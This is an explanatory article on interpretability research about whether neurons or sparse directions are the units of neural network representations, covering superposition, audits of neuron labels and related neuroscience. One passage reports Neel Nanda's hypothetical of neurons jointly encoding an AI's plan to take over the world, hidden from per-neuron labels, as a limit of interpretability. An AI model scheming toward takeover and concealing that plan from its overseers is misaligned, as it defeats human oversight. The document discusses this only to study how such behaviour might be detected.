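# Hard open questions in interpreting distributed representations in neural networks

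## What a distributed representation is, and what full access provides

In a distributed representation, each concept involves many units of a network and each unit takes part in many concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. Both terms apply to brains as well as artificial neural networks. Researchers trying to explain what a trained network computes could label a local code unit by unit, but a distributed code gives them no such obvious place to start. They can record every unit of an artificial network and change any of them, but this access has not settled what the parts of the code are or which parts the network uses.

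An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. For each input to the network, the neurons of a layer produce a list of numbers, the activation vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Neuroscientists also represent neural activity this way. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) defines the state of a neural population as a vector of the recorded neurons' activity at a given moment.

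### Local, sparse and dense codes

In connectionism, the school that models the mind with networks of simple units, the classic statement comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. They granted that local codes are easier to understand and to build. Their case for the alternative rested on what overlap does. Suppose the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units, and the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee units. Many of those units belong to the gorilla pattern too, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. A local code needs some extra process to carry the new fact across. (The overlap does harm, of course, when the two items have nothing to do with each other.)

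A simple example with coloured shapes shows how many neurons a code needs and what a later neuron can read from it. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, takes the example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, which makes sixteen objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object, which is wasteful but very flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at once, and a later neuron can use a weighted sum to pick out any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles, without also picking out black triangles or white circles.

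A sparse code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape needs eight neurons and turns on two of them per object. A new combination needs no extra neurons. But a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four neurons as a red square beside a blue circle. The code does not specify which colour goes with which shape, which Hinton and colleagues called the binding problem. The later neuron just described also cannot work with this code. Its weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than its threshold, as would those for white and triangle, while the sums for black and triangle and for white and circle stayed below it. No weights can meet these conditions, because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. A network might solve the binding problem with tags that link a colour to its shape, but *Relational Composition* (2024) points out that such tags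 could act as "features" with no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs, processing or outputs.

A dense code uses every pattern the neurons can form. Four neurons can form 2⁴ = 16 patterns, enough to give every object its own. No neuron has a meaning on its own, and for most colours, no weighted sum of the neurons' activities separates that colour from the others.

Broad, overlapping responses can also make a code more precise. Hinton and colleagues considered *n* units that encode the position of a dot in a plane. If each unit covers its own small tile, the precision along a line grows only with the square root of *n*, or with the *k*th root when the feature has *k* dimensions. If each unit instead covers a large circle of radius *r*, and the circles overlap at random, the pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. The number of edges along a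 line is proportional to *nr*, or to *nr*ᵏ⁻¹ in *k* dimensions, so doubling the radius for a six-dimensional feature multiplies the precision by 2⁵ = 32. They called this coarse coding and identified two limits. If many dots appear at once, each unit covers several and the pattern no longer distinguishes them. And since neighbouring dots activate nearly the same units, the scheme suits only tasks where neighbouring dots require similar responses.

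### The population vector

Neuroscientists arrived at the idea of population codes by recording from neurons. In the arm area of a monkey's motor cortex, many neurons fire fastest when the monkey reaches in one direction, called the neuron's preferred direction, and progressively less as the reach turns away from it. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, described how a population of 475 such cells could uniquely determine the direction of a reach. Each cell is represented by an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled by the change in the cell's firing, and the sum of these arrows is called the population vector.

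Four neurons are enough to show how this works. Their preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus direction. A negative response means the neuron fires below its resting rate. In this example, the stimulus is at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Response | Arrow (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
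| 0° | cos 30° = 0.866 | (0.866, 0) |
| 90° | cos 60° = 0.500 | (0, 0.500) |
| 180° | cos 150° = −0.866 | (0.866, 0) |
| 270° | cos 240° = −0.500 | (0, 0.500) |
| Sum | | (1.732, 1.000) |

The angle of the sum is arctan(1.000/1.732), which is 30 degrees. The population gives this angle exactly, even though no neuron has 30 degrees as its preferred angle.

Without the fourth neuron, the arrows add up to (1.732, 0.500), which points to about 16 degrees. The three remaining responses still determine the direction completely, and a different set of weights would recover it. The error comes from the rule for adding arrows, which works when the preferred directions are evenly spread. Even with four neurons and no noise, a population's activity can contain information that one reading rule fails to extract.

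In a companion paper under the same title, Kettner, Schwartz and Georgopoulos (1988) studied 274 motor cortex cells while the monkey held its hand still at various positions, and found that the firing of 63.9% of them varied with hand position. A single cell's firing rate may therefore reflect where the hand is as well as where it is going.

### When the axes of single neurons matter

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated features, are common. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, observes that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts, while many others don't clearly match any concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that each respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

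One possible reason is that the researcher is looking along the wrong axes. Take two features with strengths *a* and *b*, and a layer of two neurons. In the simplest code the first neuron carries *a* and the second carries *b*. Now rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees:

first neuron = (*a* − *b*)/√2

second neuron = (*a* + *b*)/√2

The second neuron responds equally to both features, so testing neurons one at a time would classify it as polysemantic. But the feature directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are orthogonal, so adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by √2 gives exactly *a*, regardless of *b*. The layer has two dimensions and only two features to represent. A polysemantic neuron alone therefore does not prove superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

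Whether the neuron axes matter depends on what the network does with the vector next. If the next step is only a weighted sum, one can rotate the vector and apply the reverse rotation to the weights without changing the network's output. A ReLU prevents this because it acts on each coordinate separately. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by the formulas above, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the neuron axes are not interchangeable with rotated ones. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis may encourage features to align with neurons, but they stress that it does not guarantee this.

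The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, is the running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. A few of its coordinates reach values up to twenty times larger than any other, even though all reading and writing goes through weighted sums, so individual coordinates should mean nothing in particular. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-coordinate residual stream.

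They then replaced one small normalisation step that depends on the axes and rotated a trained model. The loss barely changed, so the finished network did not need those coordinates. Next they trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, and these learned as well as the original. The outliers disappeared from the stream but persisted in the coordinates the layers compute in. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the stored axes as special. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why with a thought experiment. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent ends at the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam ends at a different one.

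*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that, across a set of modern language models, outlier dimensions generally help predict frequent words, which suggests they are not accidents of training. Training can give some axes a function even when the architecture favors none, so researchers cannot tell where to look from the architecture alone.

### Two senses of "distributed"

Olah regards a rotated code as distributed only in a trivial sense, since rotation doesn't change the geometry. He divides the remaining cases into composition and superposition. In composition, several independent features together represent an object, as the neurons for red and for circle do in the sparse code. In superposition, items share neurons so that the layer can represent more items than it has neurons, with the dense code as the extreme case.

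The two strategies draw on the same set of patterns. Four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. If features must combine freely, every combination needs its own pattern, so four features use all sixteen. If items never occur together, the same four neurons can represent sixteen of them, but a later layer then needs a nonlinear step to extract them. On Olah's account, a network trades off generalising to new combinations against storing more features than it has neurons, though people often credit distributed codes with both.

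Mixtures are possible when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at any time. Most combinations of features then rarely occur, so the patterns they would have used can represent other features. In one of Thorpe's codes, green turns on neurons A and B, and square turns on D and E. Each neuron also responds to other features, but the sum A + B still indicates green, and D + E still indicates square.

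### Reading and changing the activity

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that observe activations from causal tests, which change internal signals and measure the effect on the output. Either approach could be used to study whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural.

Researchers use probes to observe a network's representations. They collect activation vectors for many sentences, label each sentence, fit a simple classifier (often a weighted sum with a threshold), and test it on new sentences. Neuroscientists had the technique first. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a standard method for analyzing brain scans.

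There are three common kinds of causal test. Ablation sets a neuron to zero or to its average, or removes the activation vector's component along one direction. Patching runs the model on "the keys" and on "the key", then copies part of the activation vector from one run into the other to test whether the model's choice of verb changes to match. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the vector to test whether the output shifts accordingly.

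These results support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activity. In the local code for coloured shapes, a probe can detect "red" by putting equal weight on the four neurons for red objects, but Olah argues that it would be odd to say that this code has a red feature. Ablation, patching and steering show that the output depends on the part that the researcher changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this causal relevance. They distinguish it from causal role, the operation that the part performs, because the same effect can fit several accounts of that operation and the rest of the network may compensate for the change.

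Researchers have much fuller access to an artificial neural network than biologists have to a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) notes that they can record every neuron's response to millions of images without noise, and that a second laboratory can study exactly the same neuron years later. For example, researchers who work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, all know unit 447 of one layer as a car detector. Recording from a brain is less direct. Bayones and colleagues explain that modern electrodes sample hundreds or thousands of units at once but measure voltage changes from groups of nearby cells, so sorting software must then assign each spike to a putative neuron, often with corrections by hand.

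Neuroscientists also have less access to wiring. On his podcast Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll says the mapped nervous systems have about 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and over 100,000 in the fruit fly. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that even a complete map of this kind leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's file contains this information. Neuroscientists can use light to silence or activate neurons, but anyone with the file can set any artificial neuron to any value or edit a single weight.

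### Why complete data fit several descriptions

Even a complete record of a network's activations can be divided into features in more than one way. Suppose a layer of two neurons only ever produces the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One description has two features, both of which are present in the third vector. Another has three features, one for each vector, that never occur together. Both reconstruct the data exactly, so recording the same vectors more times would not help a researcher choose between them. A researcher who wants a small dictionary of features will choose the first, which needs only two directions, while one who wants sparse activity will choose the second, which has only one active feature per input.

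Later layers might settle whether the third feature is real. If their response to (1, 1) is the sum of their responses to the other two, the third feature adds nothing. If they respond to (1, 1) differently, it has some claim to be real. But using this test means making an additional assumption about what counts as a feature, and that assumption needs an argument. The problem arises in practice with sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries fitted to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active parts. Hu and colleagues consider the autoencoders' output underdetermined, and they recommend that researchers treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, direction or circuit, as a hypothesis to test.

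A network can be hard to understand even when all its weights are known. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. A compiled program contains every instruction the machine will execute but typically few of the programmer's variable names. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think the code that defines a network is far easier to understand than the tuning or connections that result from training. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Hinton and colleagues had already warned that knowing all the connections in a hand-wired network can give an illusory sense of understanding when its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

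Researchers also do not agree on what a finished explanation would look like. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Some researchers look for the parts of the code in single neurons, and others look in sparse directions, low-dimensional shapes, or the weights. They disagree about whether a network has one correct set of features, whether it uses what a probe can read, how many dimensions a representation has, and what a network gains when its neurons mix variables. It is also unclear whether two networks with matching representations compute in the same way, and how much of the activity any decomposition leaves out.

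## The view that neurons are the units

Researchers first interpreted deep networks neuron by neuron, but most of the field later gave this up. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI startup Goodfire, argued that the reasons for doing so were bad. Some of those reasons came from Cammarata's own earlier work. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made a "cat and car" neuron famous, and he started an OpenAI project that in 2023 could explain about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model. He now thinks the neurons are the understandable parts of a network, and that researchers can study them without first training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the original.

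### What a neuron does in a language model

The neurons in question are the hidden units of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of a transformer that process each word position separately. In many current models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream vector *x*, with weights *g* (the "gate") and *u* (the "up" weights), and computes

*a* = SiLU(*g·x*) × (*u·x*)

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that nearly vanishes for very negative inputs and barely changes large positive ones. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream. When the gate sum is large, *a* is close to

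(*g·x*)(*u·x*) = ¼[((*u* + *g*)*·x*)² − ((*u* − *g*)*·x*)²]

so the neuron is strongly positive when *x* points along *u* + *g* and strongly negative when it points along *g* − *u*. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as two "poles" of one neuron.

This arithmetic gives the neuron view initial support. The nonlinear step makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. Because *w* is fixed, a neuron can only push the residual stream in one direction or its opposite, whatever made it fire.

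### Generalisation or packing

Anyone who holds that neurons are the natural units has to explain why so many of them respond to a mix of different things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to adjacent ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would probably call it polysemantic, but its training history links the three patterns.

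If superposition is right, the neurons in a small network should mix unrelated things, whereas if recursive generalization is right, they should only be coarser, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network has one for each of many kinds. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports finding the coarser neurons. He also reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons easy to interpret in the last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none that were.

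Cammarata also withdraws the best-known example of a superposition circuit. *Zoom In* (2020) showed a car feature whose connections spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron takes that combination as input, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure he had described.

This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models. An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, while a language model has to handle nearly anything people write about, so the language model may have many more features to fit into each neuron.

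### The V-shaped neuron and the "pr" neuron

The cat-and-car neuron fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, considers whether the neuron detects a shared quality such as sleekness. If so, it should also fire for other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets, but the explainer reports that experiments on neurons like this one found only cats and cars.

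Cammarata looked at the images again and saw a V shape. Some of the predictions from his reading are surprising. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. If these reports are correct, the claim that only cats and cars activate it was wrong.

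Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. But if a cat's face activates the neuron more strongly than a bare V of the same size and contrast, "V detector" is an incomplete description of it.

The other striking case is a neuron in a frontier language model, described in a passage of the essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. The neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some web addresses in Base64 and on some Bengali text. Base64 rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it turns "pro" into "cHJv", so the examples have no visible connection. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr".

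Cammarata concludes that polysemanticity is often a claim about the observer. He may be right, but people can find a unifying label for almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, insulin and several other things, then labels them all as things made in Italy. Such a label is useful only if the neuron also fires for Italian goods that the labeller hasn't seen and doesn't fire for French ones. The "pr" reading does fairly well by this standard because the rules of Base64 are fixed and can't be adjusted to suit the hypothesis, whereas "V shape" can be interpreted more loosely.

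### The audits

Individual neurons can't show how common such cases are, so the essay's headline figures come from audits.

The 2023 project at OpenAI covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and only 5,203 explanations (1.7%) met the passing standard of capturing more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. For the new audit of the same model, Cammarata used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times. He estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning.

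Cammarata preliminarily estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a larger and more recent open model, about 90% of poles have one main job (not counting minor related uses), about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet explained. An automated tool was used to classify at least some of the activity. It mistakenly marked some activity of a neuron for the *Titanic* as unrelated because it only processed the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

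The 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable, as thezvi warns. The weights of GPT-2 XL didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the whole rise to 70% on that model comes from better tools and a different criterion. Sampling error is too small to explain it, at about four percentage points either way for 500 random neurons. The first audit required a short description to predict how strongly a neuron fires. The second required only that the neuron have one main meaning, which is a much easier standard. The Qwen figure also counts the positive and negative poles of each neuron separately, so a neuron with an unrelated role at each pole would fail as a single unit but pass as two.

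Cammarata acknowledges much of this. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing". He also says he included a number mainly because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

The company also produced the new figures itself. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This doesn't suggest that the numbers are wrong, but it makes an independent repeat of the audits more valuable.

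### Tests that go beyond reading examples

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word to a few of many small MLPs called experts. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe.

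They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This test is easy to pass, because a vague label like "chemistry" is enough to tell chemistry passages from random ones, even if it doesn't specify which chemistry the neuron responds to. Two further tests are harder to pass with a vague label. In the range where neurons fire strongly, activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

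Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, tests whether the sparsity holds for other models by measuring 23 open ones, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have more neurons, and the number that must stay active on each token rises about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction therefore requires examining more neurons in the larger model, even if each neuron is easier to label.

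Other groups were already moving back towards neurons before the essay. Much of this work concerns circuits, sets of connected parts that carry out one task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

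*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output using sparse latents. Keeping only the strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Neurons were worse at detecting fine-grained patterns such as particular word pairs. They were also polysemantic over broad ranges of activation, although their top activations could be as monosemantic as a transcoder's. Cammarata's case and the older pessimism can therefore both be true of the same neuron, depending on how much of its activation range one considers.

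### Counting what a neuron writes

One can also define a neuron's meaning by its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if one considers only its inputs, and the automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

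Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This answers one form of the polysemanticity objection but not another, because someone watching a neuron fire still can't tell from its activity whether the topic is passwords or scripture. Consistent with this, *Part 2* of the same study found that steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

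### Concept cells and shared axes in the brain

Neuroscientists have argued over single cells for much longer. The extreme position is that there are "grandmother cells", which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes as neurons that fire only for one high-level stimulus, however it appears. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga and colleagues came close to finding some when they recorded from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. One cell fired for varied photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and another for Halle Berry, including her written name. Such neurons are now called concept cells.

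Recordings of patients' neurons that appear to respond to a single person are weaker evidence for the neuron view than they seem. The experimenters could show only a limited set of pictures and record only a tiny fraction of a patient's neurons. If each cell responded to just one of all the people a patient knew, the experimenters would have been extremely unlikely to find a match. Each cell probably also responds to other things that the patient was not shown.

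A more general argument is that the axes defined by individual neurons are not arbitrary. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Williams, McDermott and colleagues, 2024) compared the tuning of individual units across systems, using measures that change when the representation is rotated. In both vision and hearing, brains and trained networks favoured certain axes, and the networks' axes lined up with those of the brain. If the axes were arbitrary, there would be no reason for them to agree. However, an axis that two systems share can still represent a mixture of concepts, and many cortical neurons do respond to combinations of task variables.

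### Labels from top examples

Most neuron labels begin with the inputs that activate the neuron most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a "blue" neuron should fire strongly whenever the word is "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and move the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. Top examples are evidence for only part of this standard, because they show that the neuron's strongest firings come with blue, but not that every "blue" activates it or that its weaker firings have anything to do with colour.

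Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a worse problem in an early language model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random directions had coherent patterns in their top examples about as often as trained neurons did. The explanations also changed with the dataset. This might happen even when the patterns are real, because a language model places similar sentences near one another, and the sentences furthest along any one direction will often be neighbours. Their similarity then reflects where the model places sentences and is not evidence that the direction is special.

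So a high share of readable neurons is not evidence for neurons as units until one knows the share for random directions. Defenders can reply that the "neurons" in that study were coordinates of the vectors that BERT passes between layers, where no nonlinear step picks out the axes, whereas the units that Cammarata studies sit just after such a step. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) also describes a way to find neurons without using top examples. The method uses the weights of GPT-2 Small and one short calibration text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the general context, including some that never fired on that text.

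### Switching off single neurons

Ablation experiments partly support the idea that removing a well-labelled neuron removes something specific, as one might expect if neurons are the units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted its importance to the network. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing one unit barely changed a network's overall accuracy but significantly reduced its accuracy on particular classes, which an average over all classes hides.

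Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a language model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable. This is probably the best version of the neuron view. Each neuron can have a meaning even though the answer depends on many of them, as in a code with one neuron for red and another for circle.

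Pushing a neuron's activation up or down is a different test from removing the neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library* records one model's answers to "Who are you?" as each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed alone, first up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing a single neuron can therefore change what a model says, but it reveals little about what that neuron does at its usual strength.

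### Whether a main meaning is enough

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also has an objection that would stand even if every label were right. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and knowing the main meaning of both neurons would not reveal this.

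Cammarata argues that each explained neuron constrains the explanations of those connected to it, so he expects that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for one fuzzy concept like deception. He has also come to think of neurons "more as control flow", which means asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This at least points to the circuit as the right object of study, because a circuit would show the pointed-object and sock neurons feeding the same later neuron. But GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Tracing only the active ones greatly reduces this number, though the number of active neurons a model needs grows with its size. A small average rise in loss also doesn't guarantee that nothing important was left out, since a rare and dangerous behaviour would hardly affect the average.

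Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can't be measures of the same thing. A researcher can name the main job of most neurons and still explain almost nothing of what the network does with them.

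### An audit that would decide

Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes, and an audit of meaning needs the same control at every step. Researchers outside Goodfire would draw neurons at random from several models and mix them with control directions made by rotating the same layer's activity. A direction that sums over thousands of neurons rarely peaks as sharply as a single neuron, so some of the controls should combine only a few neurons and should fire strongly about as often as real neurons do. Labellers would write descriptions without knowing which items were neurons and which were controls.

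The researchers would then test the descriptions on text from a different source, including near misses such as Italian versus French goods, or V shapes without cats. They would score the descriptions on weak activations as well as strong ones. Finally, they would replace each unit's activity with what its description predicts and measure how much the model's output worsens.

If the random directions did about as well as the neurons, the 90% would reflect how easily people and language models find themes, and there would be no special reason to treat neurons as the units. If neurons did clearly better on the strong activations but not on the weak ones, Cammarata would be right about main meanings and Nanda about completeness. If neurons did clearly better across the whole range, in models of several sizes, it would be reasonable to start from neurons and require evidence that fitted dictionaries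 add something.

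## The view that sparse directions are the units

Researchers who fit dictionaries to a network's activations assume that each concept has its own direction in activation space, usually one that involves many neurons, and that only a few of these directions are active on any one input. If so, a neuron responds to a mix of unrelated things because many of these directions involve it, and listing everything that makes it fire will not reveal the units the network uses to represent concepts.

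### Concepts as directions

This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Under it, the activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

*h* ≈ Σ *fᵢwᵢ*

Here *h* is the activation vector of a layer with *m* dimensions, and *i* indexes the *d* features. The number *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* on the current input, for example how strongly a text concerns dogs, and is zero when the feature is absent. The vector *wᵢ* is the feature's direction, which is the same for every input. A weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts have this format, and a strong version is that all of them do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes counterexamples to the strong version in some models, but the weak version is enough to justify searching for directions.

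Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) checked the additive part directly in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave a vision model one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both together. The vectors for the two separate pictures added up to roughly the vector for the combined picture. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly closer than a baseline based on how similar the separate pictures already were. The same test on raw pixels did not show a significantly closer match. They also subtracted the vector for "ball" from the vector for "pink ball" and added the difference to the vector for "elephant", which gave a vector close to the one for "pink elephant".

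Ten examples are a small sample, and additivity does not imply superposition, which also requires more features than dimensions. If the number of features *d* is no larger than the number of dimensions *m*, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. Klindt and colleagues think features are likely to outnumber dimensions because the things that can appear in the world probably outnumber the units of any network.

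### Interference

Suppose all the directions have length one, and a later neuron reads feature *i* by taking a weighted sum along *wᵢ*. It gets

*wᵢ·h* = *fᵢ* + Σ (*wᵢ·wⱼ*) *fⱼ*, summed over every other feature *j*

The second term is the interference. An *m*-dimensional space has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some overlaps *wᵢ·wⱼ* must be nonzero. The squared overlaps must add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, which is 7.5 for five directions in a plane.

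In a space with *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/*m*, so with 10,000 dimensions a typical overlap is about 0.01. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, leaving an error of around √(100/10,000) = 0.1, which is tolerable next to a signal of 1. If 100,000 features were active at once, the error would be about 3, much larger than the signal. Only active features interfere, so a network can use many overlapping directions as long as few are active at once.

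### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a layer stores two features in a single number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. One decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*).

| *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Probability | *h* | Reading of *f*₁ | Reading of *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
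| 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only in the last row. Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*) and expected squared error *p*², so the decoder explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, which is 89% when *p* is 0.1 and 99% when *p* is 0.01.

A linear decoder does much worse. If its estimate of *f*₁ rises when *h* goes from 0 to 1, it must fall by the same amount when *h* goes from 0 to −1, even though the first feature is usually absent at both 0 and −1. The variance of *h* is twice that of either feature, so the squared correlation between *h* and each feature is one half. The best linear decoder therefore explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features become. A researcher who relied on a linear probe would conclude that the layer represents both features poorly.

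Sharing also produces less error than storing one feature and ignoring the other. The expected squared error is *p* when one feature is ignored and 2*p*² in total with sharing. At *p* = 0.01, the error from sharing is fifty times smaller.

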